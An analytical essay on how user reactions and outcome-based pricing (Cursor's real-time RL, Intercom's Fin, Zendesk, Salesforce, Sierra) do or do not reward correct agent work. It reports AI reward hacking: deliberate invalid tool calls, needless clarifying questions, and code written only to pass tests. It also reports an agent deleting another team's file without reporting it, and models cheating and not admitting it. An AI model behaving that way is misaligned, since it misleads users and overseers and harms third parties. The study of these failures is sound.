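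The investigation also missed at least one fault, which the programmer johnzfitch found and describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025 removed settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. On some computers, calculations still gave the right answer but ran much more slowly, with no error message. One test took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The programmer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI corrected it the next day, 100 days after the release.

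The fault can't explain complaints from September, and nobody knows how many of the later ones it caused. But it shows that a complaint without an identified cause may still be justified. The same could be true of some complaints about Claude Code. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 sessions, in which she dated the decline to February. But the earliest change Anthropic named came on 4 March. There might have been an earlier fault, or her team's work might have become harder.

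To find out how well complaints track an agent's quality, one would need to know

P(complaints rise | the agent got worse) − P(complaints rise | the agent did not)

The published investigations can't be used to estimate either probability, because companies investigate when complaints have already risen. Companies would rarely learn of a decline that nobody noticed, and they have little reason to publish an investigation that found the complaints baseless.

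### Why falling trust is not better judgement

Many programmers have become more sceptical of AI's output, according to Stack Overflow's surveys. In 2025, 33% of developers trusted its accuracy, down from 43% a year earlier, as The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

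Scepticism makes users better at telling good work from bad only if it lowers their approval of wrong work by more than their approval of correct work. Suppose programmers approve 90% of correct work and 60% of wrong work, then lose trust and approve 70% and 40%. They accept fewer errors but also reject more correct work, so correctness sensitivity stays at 0.3.

It isn't clear whether trust has continued to fall. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. Much of the apparent increase may come from the wording, because the 2026 answers let people attach conditions to their trust. The 87% includes the 16% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% don't trust it for most work.

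The most common answer, chosen by 48% of respondents, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. People who followed this rule well would have high correctness sensitivity, but they would have to know when they had actually verified something. In the gym experiment, most participants who failed to repair a silent defect were confident that their code met every requirement.

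## What happens when an agent is trained on its users' reactions

A developer can also train an agent on users' reactions so that its next version gets better reactions. This training rewards what users approve of, even where that differs from what is correct. The most detailed public account of such training for a coding agent comes from Cursor, whose code editor includes its own coding model, Composer. Cursor's method improved users' reactions, but the company hasn't shown how much of the improvement came from more correct work.

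### How Cursor turns reactions into training

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described what Cursor calls real-time RL. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards.
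3. It calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Cursor trains on reactions from real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Because the cycle is short, users are reacting to the version in training, or one very close to it. Training on older data could keep strengthening a habit after it stopped being useful.

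In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward used to train Composer 2. But there is a public example from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which the company trained on user reactions before Composer. In the simplified version that ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes, Tab gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

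0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. As ZenML points out, the rate would have risen even if no suggestion had improved, because the model now withheld the ones users were most likely to reject. Withholding suggestions is useful in autocomplete, where a bad one interrupts the programmer, but less useful in an agent that somebody has asked to do a job.

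### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested its real-time training of Composer 1.5 on users and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two are user reactions and the third is speed. Jackson and colleagues report no separate measure of correctness, and they don't say whether the new version did better on the automated tests. Those tests would probably have stopped a version that had become much worse at programming.

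More correct code would produce results like these, but so could other changes. Users may complain less because they wait less. The share of edits they keep can also rise because the agent attempts fewer difficult ones. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy requests and 50% of those on 20 hard requests, which is 82% overall. If the agent instead answers ten of the hard requests with a question, users keep 77 of 90 edits, or 86%, even though the edits are no better and ten users have not received one.

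Still, these signals are probably better than those available in chat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users attached to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers first trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when the predictions had a small weight in training and 28% more when they had a larger one, but the larger weight also reduced the helpfulness score further. Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers optimized the reward too strongly, the chatbot began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

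Users are unlikely to keep a broken function in their project just because the agent said a warm goodbye, even if the goodbye made them like the agent more. This supports the optimistic view that observable outcomes make user feedback more sensitive to correctness, at least for hacks that rely on tone.

### Two hacks that Cursor found

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cursor disclosed two examples in Composer.

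The first involved tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the problem.

The second resembles Tab's silence. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

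*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots for a consumer product, reports the opposite bias. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the models learned to reward flattery. The team judged these models unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

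Users of both products may have felt the same about clarifying questions, but the developers recorded different reactions and attributed them to different parts of the agent's behaviour.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also less likely to succeed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are "less forgiving" because they need the work done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is by definition better.

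The two hacks Cursor describes don't support this argument very well. Neither fooled users into approving wrong work. A user whose task failed after a broken tool call may have been quite unforgiving, but Cursor was discarding that example. The needless questions showed up in a statistic covering many sessions, and a single user would have had trouble telling them from sensible ones. Unhappy users may have prompted Cursor to investigate, but the article doesn't mention any.

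The argument also says little about hacks that users like. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from an AI safety organisation, describes agents that write solutions which work only for the automated tests that check them. Consider how a user might react to this and three other kinds of behaviour:

| What the agent does | What the user sees | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
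| Issues a broken command and leaves the task undone | No result | Complaint |
| Asks a needless question | A plausible question | Patience at first, then irritation |
| Writes code that works only on the test cases | Passing tests | Approval, perhaps a complaint weeks later |
| Frees disk space by deleting another team's files | More disk space | Approval from the user, a complaint from the other team |

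Training on reactions should reduce the first kind, provided the developer counts the complaints. It could easily increase the last two.

Cursor's next model produced more hacks, this time in simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one exercise required the model to rewrite a feature that had been removed from a project. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct missing code. Cursor found both hacks with AI monitoring tools. In a real project, a user might well be grateful to an agent that recovered lost code from a cache. So some reward hacks are a problem only in training, and users would be right not to complain about them.

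### Training that made wrong programs more convincing

The best-known experiment on how this kind of training affects people's judgement predates today's coding agents. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it was produced before or after the training.

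For the questions, the reward came from models of human preferences, one of them based on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgements of programs to do the same, so the researchers watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human judgements nearly as well as human judges agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

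Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more for correct judgements. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, while the programs' correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

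The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

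This experiment is directly relevant to the optimistic view because the students could see outcomes. Seeing a program pass a few easy tests was not enough to judge its correctness once training had optimised programs to pass easy tests. When Wen and colleagues instead used the full set of tests as the reward, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they call major bugs in the original code, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and re-ran one experiment, on question-answering, and reported that the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose to over 70%. They still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for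 human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They didn't re-run the programming experiment, so they neither confirmed nor refuted its 18-point rise in approval of wrong programs.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on ratings raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. On shopping advice, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Such habits may also spread to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks of truthfulness. Models trained on immediate ratings scored lower than they had before training, and lower than models trained on ratings given after the outcome.

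All these models were small by current standards. The results are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not good evidence of how strong it is in a commercial agent, whose developer combines user reactions with tests and other rewards.

### Would longer tasks give crisper feedback?

Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", since the user will judge a complete outcome.

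A programmer can't always tell whether one edit to a payment system is right, but she can try a payment once the system is finished. But the finished system is larger than a single edit, so if she tries the same few things as before, she'll check a smaller share of it.

Even if feedback does become more sensitive to correctness, the developer might learn more slowly. When a new version does a given amount of additional correct work, approval rises in proportion to correctness sensitivity, s. The number of reactions needed to detect the improvement is roughly proportional to

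1 / s²

If sensitivity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the developer needs only a quarter as many reactions. But if reactions also become ten times rarer, the developer would still be worse off. Users who run several agents at once could make up some of the shortfall.

A user's reaction to a long task also reveals less about where the agent went wrong. Cursor's article on Composer 2.5, published two months after the prediction, describes the final reward as a noisy signal of where a mistake happened. If an agent makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, that mistake hardly affects the reward for the whole task.

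Cursor solves this by inserting a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the record just before the mistake. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool. Cursor then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint, changing only its behaviour at that step. This feedback is precise because of the developer's hint, not because of anything the user provides.

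Even when outcomes are complete, simulated training has another advantage over training on real users' reactions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for Composer's training, explained that a model in a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. Training can then compare good attempts with bad ones. A real user sees only one attempt, and a bad reaction to it may just mean that the task was hard. Cassano called real-time training "pretty inefficient" at present and expects its cycle to lengthen again as tasks get longer.

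Developers could learn more from rare reactions by tracking several of them over time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict a range of user behaviours at different delays instead of a single positive reaction, partly to make reward hacks easier to diagnose. For a coding agent, these behaviours might include keeping the code today, rewriting it next week and returning to the agent next month. If training led more users to keep the code at first, but also led more to rewrite it later and fewer to return, the developer would have reason to suspect that the code merely looked good.

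Observable outcomes seem to make user feedback clearer about whether a finished piece of work works in the cases the user tried, but not about which of the agent's decisions deserve the credit or blame.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

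| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top may therefore be chance, though the difference between 4% and 63% clearly isn't. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, not to everyday work, where an agent may have fewer opportunities to cheat.

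In one scenario, similar to the disk-space example above, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

### Does annoyance give developers a reason to reduce cheating?

Users complain about cheating when they find it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, which an AI model sorted by type. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user wanted, and 17% concern destructive actions. Only 6% concern reward hacking and 1% tampering with tests. The reports are unverified and don't measure how common each type is, but the pattern is what you would expect if users mostly report what they can see.

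How strongly such complaints discourage cheating depends on how often users catch it and on how they treat an agent that admits failure. Suppose an agent can't complete a task honestly. It can admit this or cheat. Let the reward be 1 if the user approves, −f if the agent admits failure and −k if the user catches it cheating, which happens with probability d. Cheating then has the higher expected reward if

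(1 − d) − d·k > −f

which is the same as

d < (1 + f) / (1 + k)

With f = 0.2 and k = 1, cheating gets the agent more reward than failing honestly unless users catch at least 60% of cheats. Participants in the gym experiment recognised 45% of silent defects, which wouldn't be enough. If users are angrier and k is 3, catching 30% is enough. But if users give an honest failure the same thumbs-down as a cheat, f equals k, and cheating gets more reward unless they catch every case.

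Annoyance can therefore make up for poor detection, but only if the reward reflects how annoyed users are. A customer who catches an agent faking a test may cancel and tell others, so the company could lose more than one thumbs-down reflects. That gives it a reason to correct the training even when the recorded reactions don't correct it.

Gray Swan's results are partly consistent with this kind of pressure. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. But Google and xAI also have paying customers, and some of their models cheat in more than half of the runs. Differences in training methods, safety research or priorities may matter more than customers. The tracker can't separate these causes. Its publicity could also add to the pressure by showing customers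 cheating that they would otherwise miss.

Other evidence suggests that user pressure is weakest where cheating is hardest to detect. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, CyberScoop reports, every model attempted to cheat, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. The tests covered models up to ChatGPT 5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which newer models have since replaced. If the same holds for current models, a user who suspects cheating can't rely on the agent to admit it.

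An agent's behavior also depends on what it believes will get its work accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Many users accept work on that basis. In the first round, before the agents had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated. Rejecting the cheats didn't help much, because most agents that saw a teammate's rejected cheat copied it anyway. These experiments didn't retrain the models, so they don't show what repeated rejection would do over months of training.

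*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the code that checks the result. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a developer could satisfy most of its customers on routine work and still sell an agent that cheats on difficult tasks, where customers are least able to check the results.

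In the same benchmark, simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, and this remedy doesn't depend on customers noticing anything.

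## Outcome-based pricing as a test of the idea

Under outcome-based pricing, a business pays an AI vendor for a defined result, such as a resolved support request, instead of for seats or usage. If people can tell whether an agent's work is correct, this pricing should make the vendor's revenue depend on their judgement, without ratings. It is most developed in customer service, where vendors usually bill when a customer stops asking for help. But a customer may also stop because she believed a wrong answer.

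### What a price per result requires

A vendor that charges by the seat earns the same this month whether its agent is right or wrong, though errors may lose it the customer later. A vendor that charges per result loses money on each failure as it happens. Charging per result requires a result that both sides can verify and attribute to the agent, and that appears soon enough to bill for.

Support meets these conditions better than most work. In an interview with the billing company Chargebee, Aisling O'Reilly, head of pricing at the software company Intercom, said that many AI products are valuable but their makers can't measure the value reliably enough to charge for it. Intercom was already recording whether support conversations were resolved before it had an AI agent. Its price is therefore based on something it could already count, and the multitask model predicts that the company's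 effort will go towards what it counts.

### What counts as a resolution

In 2023, Intercom launched Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses by chat, email and phone. The company later renamed itself after the agent. Salesforce (2026) announced on 10 September that it had completed its purchase of the company.

*Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page by Sher, describes the current billing rules. Intercom charges the business $0.99 per resolution, at most once per conversation. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. For businesses that combine Fin with another company's support software, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page.

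The rules also protect the business. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin only returned a greeting or passed the conversation to a person because the customer asked for one or seemed frustrated. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

Intercom still counts some conversations with frustrated customers as successes. Sher acknowledges that Intercom charges when a customer is unhappy with an answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. A business can set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person, gets these questions and gives up, Intercom also counts the conversation as resolved. Elsewhere on the same help page, though, Intercom promises never to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

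When Fin isn't sure what a customer means and the customer doesn't reply to its last message, Fin earns 99 cents if that message was a guess and nothing if it was a clarifying question. This rule discourages Fin from asking questions, the opposite of Cursor's early reward for Composer, which made needless questions attractive.

### A wrong answer about a refund

Suppose the online shop accepts returns for 60 days. A customer who bought an $80 jacket 45 days ago asks whether she can still return it, and Fin tells her that the limit is 30 days. She believes it and closes the window. Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges the shop $0.99. If she had typed "Ok thanks" first, Intercom would have recorded a confirmed resolution, but her reply would show only that she believed the answer.

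She asked because she didn't know the policy, so she is unlikely to notice the mistake. The shop knows the policy but doesn't know what she was told unless someone there reads the transcript.

Customers notice other errors without looking for them. If Fin tells a customer that her refund is on its way when nobody has issued one, she will probably notice within a couple of weeks. Intercom then deducts the charge if she returns to the same conversation. If she phones the shop or starts a new chat instead, the first charge apparently stands, because the rule doesn't address those cases, and the new chat could produce a second charge.

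The effect on the vendor's revenue follows from the formula for overall approval, with "billed" in place of "approved":

revenue per conversation = $0.99 · [c·p + (1 − c)·q]

Here c is the share of conversations with a correct answer, p the probability of a charge after a correct answer and q the probability of a charge after a wrong one. The nearest available figure for q is probably 0.5, from Potts and Sudhof's ChatGPT conversations, where users gave no sign of a problem in half of the failed conversations with several exchanges. For 1,000 conversations with c = 0.7, p = 0.95 and q = 0.5, Intercom would bill 665 correct answers and 150 wrong ones and earn about $807. About 18% of the billed answers would be wrong.

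If the vendor then corrected ten of the wrong answers, it would earn an extra $4.46 on average. If it instead got ten customers who would have complained to leave quietly, it would earn an extra $9.90. Under per-seat pricing, neither change would affect this month's revenue. Pricing per resolution therefore rewards correctness, but on these numbers the vendor earns more than twice as much from keeping a customer from complaining as from correcting an answer.

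The 50% figure comes from general chat in 2023 and 2024, and people with money at stake may well complain more. There seem to be no independent public figures on how many billed resolutions are wrong, for Fin or any other support agent. A researcher would need transcripts, the business's policies and records of what happened to each customer afterwards to produce them, and only the businesses hold all three.

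### Whose reaction reaches the vendor

A programmer who uses a coding agent often judges the work, lives with its consequences and has some say in whether her company keeps paying. In customer service, different people fill these roles. A vendor sells the agent, a shop pays for it, and the shop's customers receive its answers.

Intercom gets the customer's reaction sooner and more often than the shop's, because every conversation ends with either a charge or no charge. But the customer didn't choose the agent and can't cancel it. If she gets frustrated and stops buying from the shop, Intercom's records look the same as if she were satisfied. The shop judges the agent later, and over many conversations at once, when it disputes a bill or decides whether to renew.

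The shop's interests also differ from the customer's. The wrong answer about the jacket saved the shop an $80 refund, so it had no immediate financial reason to correct the error. If it found the error, it might still correct it out of honesty, or because it feared bad reviews or a consumer-protection complaint. A mistaken refund outside the policy, however, costs the shop money and shows up in its accounts. The vendor will therefore probably hear more about answers that were too generous than about ones that were too strict.

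### The case that interests are aligned

Vendors argue that this pricing gives them a strong reason to improve. In Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), chief technology officer Darragh Curran writes that the price tied revenue directly to Fin's performance. O'Reilly told Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, that the whole company now focuses on raising the share of conversations Fin resolves.

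The argument is strongest on costs. Intercom pays for the AI model in every conversation, even when Fin fails, so it takes on a risk that the business using Fin would otherwise bear. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that when Intercom set the price at $0.99 per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21. If a conversation costs Intercom 40 cents (an invented figure) and Fin resolves 40% of conversations, each resolution costs $1.00, a cent more than the price. If Fin resolves 76%, the cost falls to 53 cents. A vendor that charged for every conversation would gain much less from the same improvement.

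Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% in March 2026, and by September the company's figure was 76% (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). Much of this increase probably comes from better answers, because people do ask again when an answer obviously doesn't help. But these are the vendor's own figures, and they include assumed resolutions. The rate would have risen in the same way if every additional resolution had been a wrong answer that customers believed.

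Outcome-based pricing also compares well with the per-seat pricing it replaced. A company that charges per seat for human support staff earns less when its AI agent makes some of those staff unnecessary. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, by Intercom's competitor Sierra, calls this a conflict of interest and suggests that buyers ask how much their seat bill will shrink. Removing that conflict is useful even if the definition of a result is imperfect.

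### Payment for a handoff

In March 2026, Intercom began charging $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business has configured to end in a handoff to a person or an automated workflow. In a disputed transaction, for example, Fin might identify the customer, look up the payment, fill in a form and pass everything to an employee for approval. Previously, Intercom earned nothing if a person had to join the conversation, and handoffs that happen because Fin couldn't help are still free.

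Intercom explains that more capable agents do useful work even when a company's rules require a human to decide. That explanation seems fair. O'Reilly had already told Chargebee that Fin did a lot of valuable work that Intercom didn't charge for.

The change has two opposite effects on correctness. An employee who receives the case knows the shop's policies and can see what Fin collected, so someone who can recognise an error is more likely to see it. The vendor also no longer loses money by involving a person, at least where the business asked for it. But the charge depends on whether Fin completed the procedure. If Fin looked up the wrong payment and the employee has to start again, the published rules don't describe a deduction, although the business could presumably complain.

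The prices for sales conversations create a sharper incentive. Fin can check whether a potential buyer meets a business's criteria. Sher lists a charge of $9.99 if Fin classifies the person as qualified and routes them accordingly, and $0.99 if it classifies them as unqualified. The vendor therefore earns about ten times as much when Fin qualifies someone. If Fin books a call with the sales team, a salesperson will soon discover a bad match. But the higher charge also applies when Fin sends a qualified person to sign up on their own, and then there may be no salesperson to notice a mistake.

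### How other vendors define a result

The main competitors describe their prices in similar language, but they treat a silent customer differently:

| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | From $1.50 (2025) | $2 | Set by contract |
| Customer falls silent after an answer | Charge | Charge if an AI model judges the request resolved | Charge after at least two turns | Depends on agreed criteria |
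| A person takes over | Free, unless the business configured the handoff | Free | Free, unless the final feedback is positive | Free in most cases |

The Zendesk price comes from IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*.

Salesforce began offering its Help Agent in July 2026 and promised in its launch announcement that a business pays nothing if the customer asks for a person or "walks away unhappy". The formal definition is narrower than that promise. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* (Martin) reports the explanation that Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product head, gave a trade site in July or August. For Salesforce to charge, the conversation must have at least two turns and the final feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer asked for a person, the final feedback must be explicitly positive.

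A session counts as resolved if the customer gives no feedback and lets it run out, after two hours of messaging or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next. So if a customer leaves unhappy, Salesforce charges for the session unless she tells the agent that she is unhappy.

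Since May 2026, Zendesk (2026) has divided the requests its AI agents handle into contained resolutions, where no human agent was involved and the customer didn't follow up, and verified resolutions, where additional signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome. It charges only for verified resolutions, so a customer's silence isn't enough. The jacket conversation would count at least as contained, but the shop would pay only if the resolution were verified.

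A language model does most of the verification. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. This should exclude many cases that Fin's rules would include, such as a polite answer to the wrong question. It's less clear that it would catch the error about the jacket. "You can return items within 30 days" is a complete and relevant answer, and a model would need access to the shop's policy, which allows 60 days, to detect the error.

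Zendesk describes this confirmation as independent because a separate model performs it, but Zendesk runs both models and receives the payment. The evaluator may still be unbiased, though a buyer would have more reason to trust it if an outside firm had tested it on conversations with known errors.

The new categories also changed Zendesk's headline figure. The automated resolution rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts contained ones as well:

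new rate = (contained + verified) / all conversations

If 100 conversations include 40 verified and 20 contained resolutions, counting both raises the rate from 40% to 60%, with no change in the service or the bill. Zendesk told its customers to expect a higher rate, but comparisons with Fin's 76% or Salesforce's 70% still reflect differences in how the rates are defined as well as differences between the agents.

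Timing limits all these checks. Zendesk evaluates messaging conversations two hours after the first message by default, and email conversations after 72 hours. A customer may not notice a missing refund until a week later.

Sierra agrees on the criteria with each business in advance. Besides resolved conversations, it can charge for a sale or for a "saved cancellation", where a customer who wanted to leave decides to stay. It prices differently where charging for results makes little sense, such as for an agent that only greets and routes callers. Individual criteria could be stricter or looser than any standard definition, and outsiders can't tell which. In *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Morgan asks who ultimately decides whether a result was good enough to justify the charge, and what happens when an agent completes 90% of a task before handing it over.

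### What the paying business can check

Businesses that pay per result have a reason to check individual results, and some do. On Zendesk's forum, one customer objected that its bot's out-of-hours message counted as a resolution even though it only linked to a contact form. Another said its biggest problem with the feature was that tickets were tagged "resolved" when the requester had never marked them as solved. Zendesk replied in the discussion thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* that a team was studying whether to change the definition of a resolution and add AI evaluation to one type of automatic reply. In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for another type, which had previously counted as a resolution if nobody responded within 72 hours.

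This is real feedback, and it seems to have helped make the definition stricter. But it came from businesses that could easily see a charge was undeserved, and a charge for a confident wrong answer looks legitimate.

To find those, a business has to read transcripts. Intercom shows which conversations it charged for, and Dave Lynch, one of its engineering heads, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that businesses can review them and confirm the value themselves. A shop that checked 200 random billed conversations against its own policies, at three minutes each, would need ten hours. If 10% were wrong, it would know the error rate to within about four percentage points. A large shop could spare the time, and the result would be far more informative than the resolution rate.

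A satisfaction survey would be cheaper but would miss mostly the same errors as the bill. The customer with the jacket may give Fin five stars because she doesn't know that it misled her, just as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment didn't know when they first rated their chatbot. A survey sent two weeks later could reveal that her refund was missing, but not that Fin had misquoted the policy.

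In a dispute, Salesforce can supply transcripts and session counts, which Martin says are meant to verify that the company applied its rules correctly. Those rules can allow a charge for a wrong answer. Mansfield, who advises companies on negotiating with Salesforce, therefore recommends that buyers put definitions and examples in the order form, along with terms for billing reports, disputes and recourse if the reported resolution rate doesn't match their experience.

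Refunding the price of a wrong answer isn't a strong deterrent by itself. Suppose the shop audits a share m of its billed conversations, and the vendor pays a penalty F for each wrong one it finds. A wrong answer that passes as a resolution then earns the vendor an average of

$0.99 − m·F

If the shop checks 2% of conversations, F must exceed $49.50 before such an answer loses the vendor money on average. A 99-cent refund alone would reduce the vendor's average gain by only about two cents. The published rules for Fin and Help Agent contain no such penalty, though large buyers may negotiate one.

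The threat of losing the contract could have the same effect. A large shop may be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to a vendor, so the vendor has good reason to avoid a scandal over wrong answers. But the threat depends on the shop finding the wrong answers, and a shop that looks mainly at the resolution rate may renew with the agent that is best at ending conversations rather than the most accurate one.

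### Results that are easier to verify

Some results, such as those of chargeback disputes, leave a better record than the end of a chat. A chargeback is a bank's reversal of a payment that the cardholder disputes. Merchants can contest chargebacks, and some vendors do this for them in return for a share of the money recovered. An outside institution decides each case, the amount is exact, and the vendor's submission connects it to the result. The merchant can check whether the money was returned, so it doesn't have to judge the quality of the vendor's argument.

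Even here, the vendor is paid for winning the dispute, which isn't quite the same as being right. It could win against a cardholder with a legitimate complaint. It might also put little effort into small or difficult cases, since neglecting them loses it only its share. The chargeback lets the merchant verify the outcome but doesn't help the cardholder.

Sierra's saved cancellations fall somewhere between a chargeback and a support answer in how easily the business can verify them. It can easily verify that a subscription continued, but not that the agent was the reason, because some customers would have stayed anyway. Estimating how many would require a randomized comparison with customers who didn't talk to the agent. An agent could also save cancellations by making it tedious to leave. The business would see more revenue, at least for a while, and the annoyed customer would again have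 no part in the contract.

So the quality of the feedback depends less on whether the vendor charges for results than on who certifies them. A bank that decides a dispute has its own evidence, whereas a support customer has only the agent's answer to judge by.

### How common such prices are

Outcome-based pricing is becoming more common, but most AI companies still don't use it. Rike and Buchanan report that in a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. The survey doesn't show how much of their revenue comes from it, and a company can use several kinds of price at once. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, for example, lists credits, conversations, user licences and resolutions.

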